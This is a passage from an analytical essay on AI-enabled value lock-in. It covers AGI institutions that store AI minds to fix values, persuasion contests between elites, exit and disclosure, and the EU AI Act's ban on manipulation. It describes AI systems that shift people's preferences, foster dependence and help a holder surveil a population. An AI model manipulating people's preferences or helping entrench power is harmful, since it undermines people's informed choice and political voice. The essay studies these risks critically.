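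They argue that lock-in would become feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. An institution could record its values by storing entire AI minds, with many copies to guard against errors. If newer systems began to think differently, it could consult a fresh copy of an original. If it already dominated the world economically and militarily, it could also watch everyone closely enough to stop rivals from arming themselves or leaving for space.

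Past regimes often changed because foreigners intervened, leaders died, new technology favoured other values, or soldiers and officials rebelled. AI systems need not die, and an institution that relied on loyal AI systems would have fewer people who could rebel. A world government would have no foreign enemies on Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address whether lock-in is possible rather than how likely it is. They are more confident that an institution could store its AI systems' values accurately than that it could prevent every gradual change in them.

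They also suggest that a very rich society might be more willing to pay for stability, because it would give up little comfort. Abundance would then weaken the motive to give people wants that are cheap to satisfy, but make it easier to fix values permanently. Since the definition concerns only powerful actors, a holder could do this by fixing its own values, even if that left everyone else resentful.

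In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson responds sceptically to a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Hanson argues that lock-in would require one power to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. Only one of MacAskill's scenarios seems to him at all capable of this, in which a single AI system suddenly leaps ahead of everyone else, and he doubts that it will happen. His doubts count against the likelihood of lock-in more than its feasibility, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution.

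MacAskill returned to the subject in 2025 in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where he estimates that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power. His summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists possible causes, including a global concentration of power, institutions enforced by AGI, and the widespread design of new beings. He says he isn't confident that these will happen, and his estimate is a personal judgment. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he recommends keeping options open, for instance by preventing autocracy after AGI arrives.

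A managed population could lose a great deal even if the arrangement didn't last millions of years. Fifty years would take up most of a person's adult life.

### Rivals

A second version of Kunievsky's model has two elites that take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An even split is now risky, because the next elite can easily tip it. An elite may instead build a majority just large enough that its rival would gain nothing by paying to overturn it. The table shows how large that majority must be when each elite has only one turn. The costs are again invented, and each elite values getting its way at 1.

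| Cost of moving opinion by a share *x* | How far the rival would move opinion | Majority that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 25*x*² | Less than 20 points | 70% |
| 6.25*x*² | Less than 40 points | 90% |
| 4*x*² | Less than 50 points | 100% |
| Less than 4*x*² | As far as it needs to | None |

As persuasion gets cheaper, an elite needs a larger majority to be safe from its rival, until even unanimous support is not enough. This helps explain why, in Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, neither elite can deter the other once persuasion is cheap enough, and opinion moves to an even split.

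Rivalry in this model changes which opinions people end up with, but it doesn't leave them to make up their own minds. A 90% majority might look like a real consensus even though one elite built it to block the other. But the model probably understates how much rivalry can help people think for themselves. Only the elite in power can persuade anyone, so people never hear both sides at once. The two elites also take turns in power whatever the public thinks, so people can't reward an elite for not trying to shape their opinions.

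### Leaving

Leaving would protect the people who left but put little pressure on an AI holder. Rulers have usually had reason to fear departures because they would lose workers and taxpayers, whereas an AI holder would lose people it was paying to support. It might even be glad if those who still wanted a say in government left, since the remaining population would be more content on average without the holder having changed anyone's mind.

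Leaving could also become harder, and future generations can't leave the world they inherit. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more of culture and social life goes through AI systems, people who avoid them will be increasingly cut off. Parts of life might come to require an AI system, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

People who stay in a country can still be influenced by how people live elsewhere. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. That comparison would have less effect on a managed population that was already comfortable. Its members would have to notice that people elsewhere had more say over their lives, and still care about the difference.

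### Disclosure

How much disclosure helps depends on what firms have to reveal. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, covering cases in which people are likely to be unaware that a system is trying to influence them, how it does so, or how it affects their decisions, values and beliefs. A label saying that an assistant is an AI system would tell them none of this. A notice that its makers had designed it to keep people talking would tell users about the attempt, but not whether it had worked on them.

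Margondai and colleagues suggest a way to give her that information. They describe medical software that asks a doctor for a preliminary diagnosis before it shows its own, which gives the doctor practice and creates a record of how well the doctor judges without help. An assistant could similarly ask a woman what she thinks of a new housing plan before giving its own assessment. In earlier research that they cite, such designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions from AI, but people found them more demanding and liked them less. Firms that compete for users would therefore have a reason to leave them out unless the law required them.

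Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring how AI systems in use influence people and tracking how much of the most widely consumed content humans still make. This could reveal a change even if nobody is complaining about it.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the draft AI Act that would ban AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban would apply only if the system distorted someone's behaviour by making them less able to make an informed decision, and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm. A second ban would cover systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including their social or economic situation. Depending on an AI holder for income might have counted as such a vulnerability.

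Franklin and colleagues object that these bans cover behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what a person wants now, and any harmful behaviour might come so much later that the ban would miss it. For example, a woman in the managed population might gradually stop caring about politics but show no sign of it for years, until she stayed at home on election day. They recommend also banning systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. They were criticising a draft, which the EU negotiated further before adopting the Act in 2024. Their objection applies to the law in force only to the extent that its ban still covers behaviour alone.

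Even if the law also covered preferences, a court would need a baseline to decide whether a holder had distorted them, and there may be no good one. The court would also have to find that people who said they were content had been significantly harmed. Harm would be easier to establish if the law named capabilities that people must keep, such as taking part in politics.

The word "purposefully" could also excuse a holder that had only trained its systems to win approval. Franklin and colleagues discuss a test that judges purpose by what a system does. Under it, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to that outcome, and benefits from it. Oberman's adviser would probably meet these conditions even if none of its developers wanted people to become reliant on it.

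Such a ban can restrain a company only while courts and voters have power over it. If the government holds the AI, it would have to enforce the ban against itself, perhaps in courts that use its AI systems to interpret the law.
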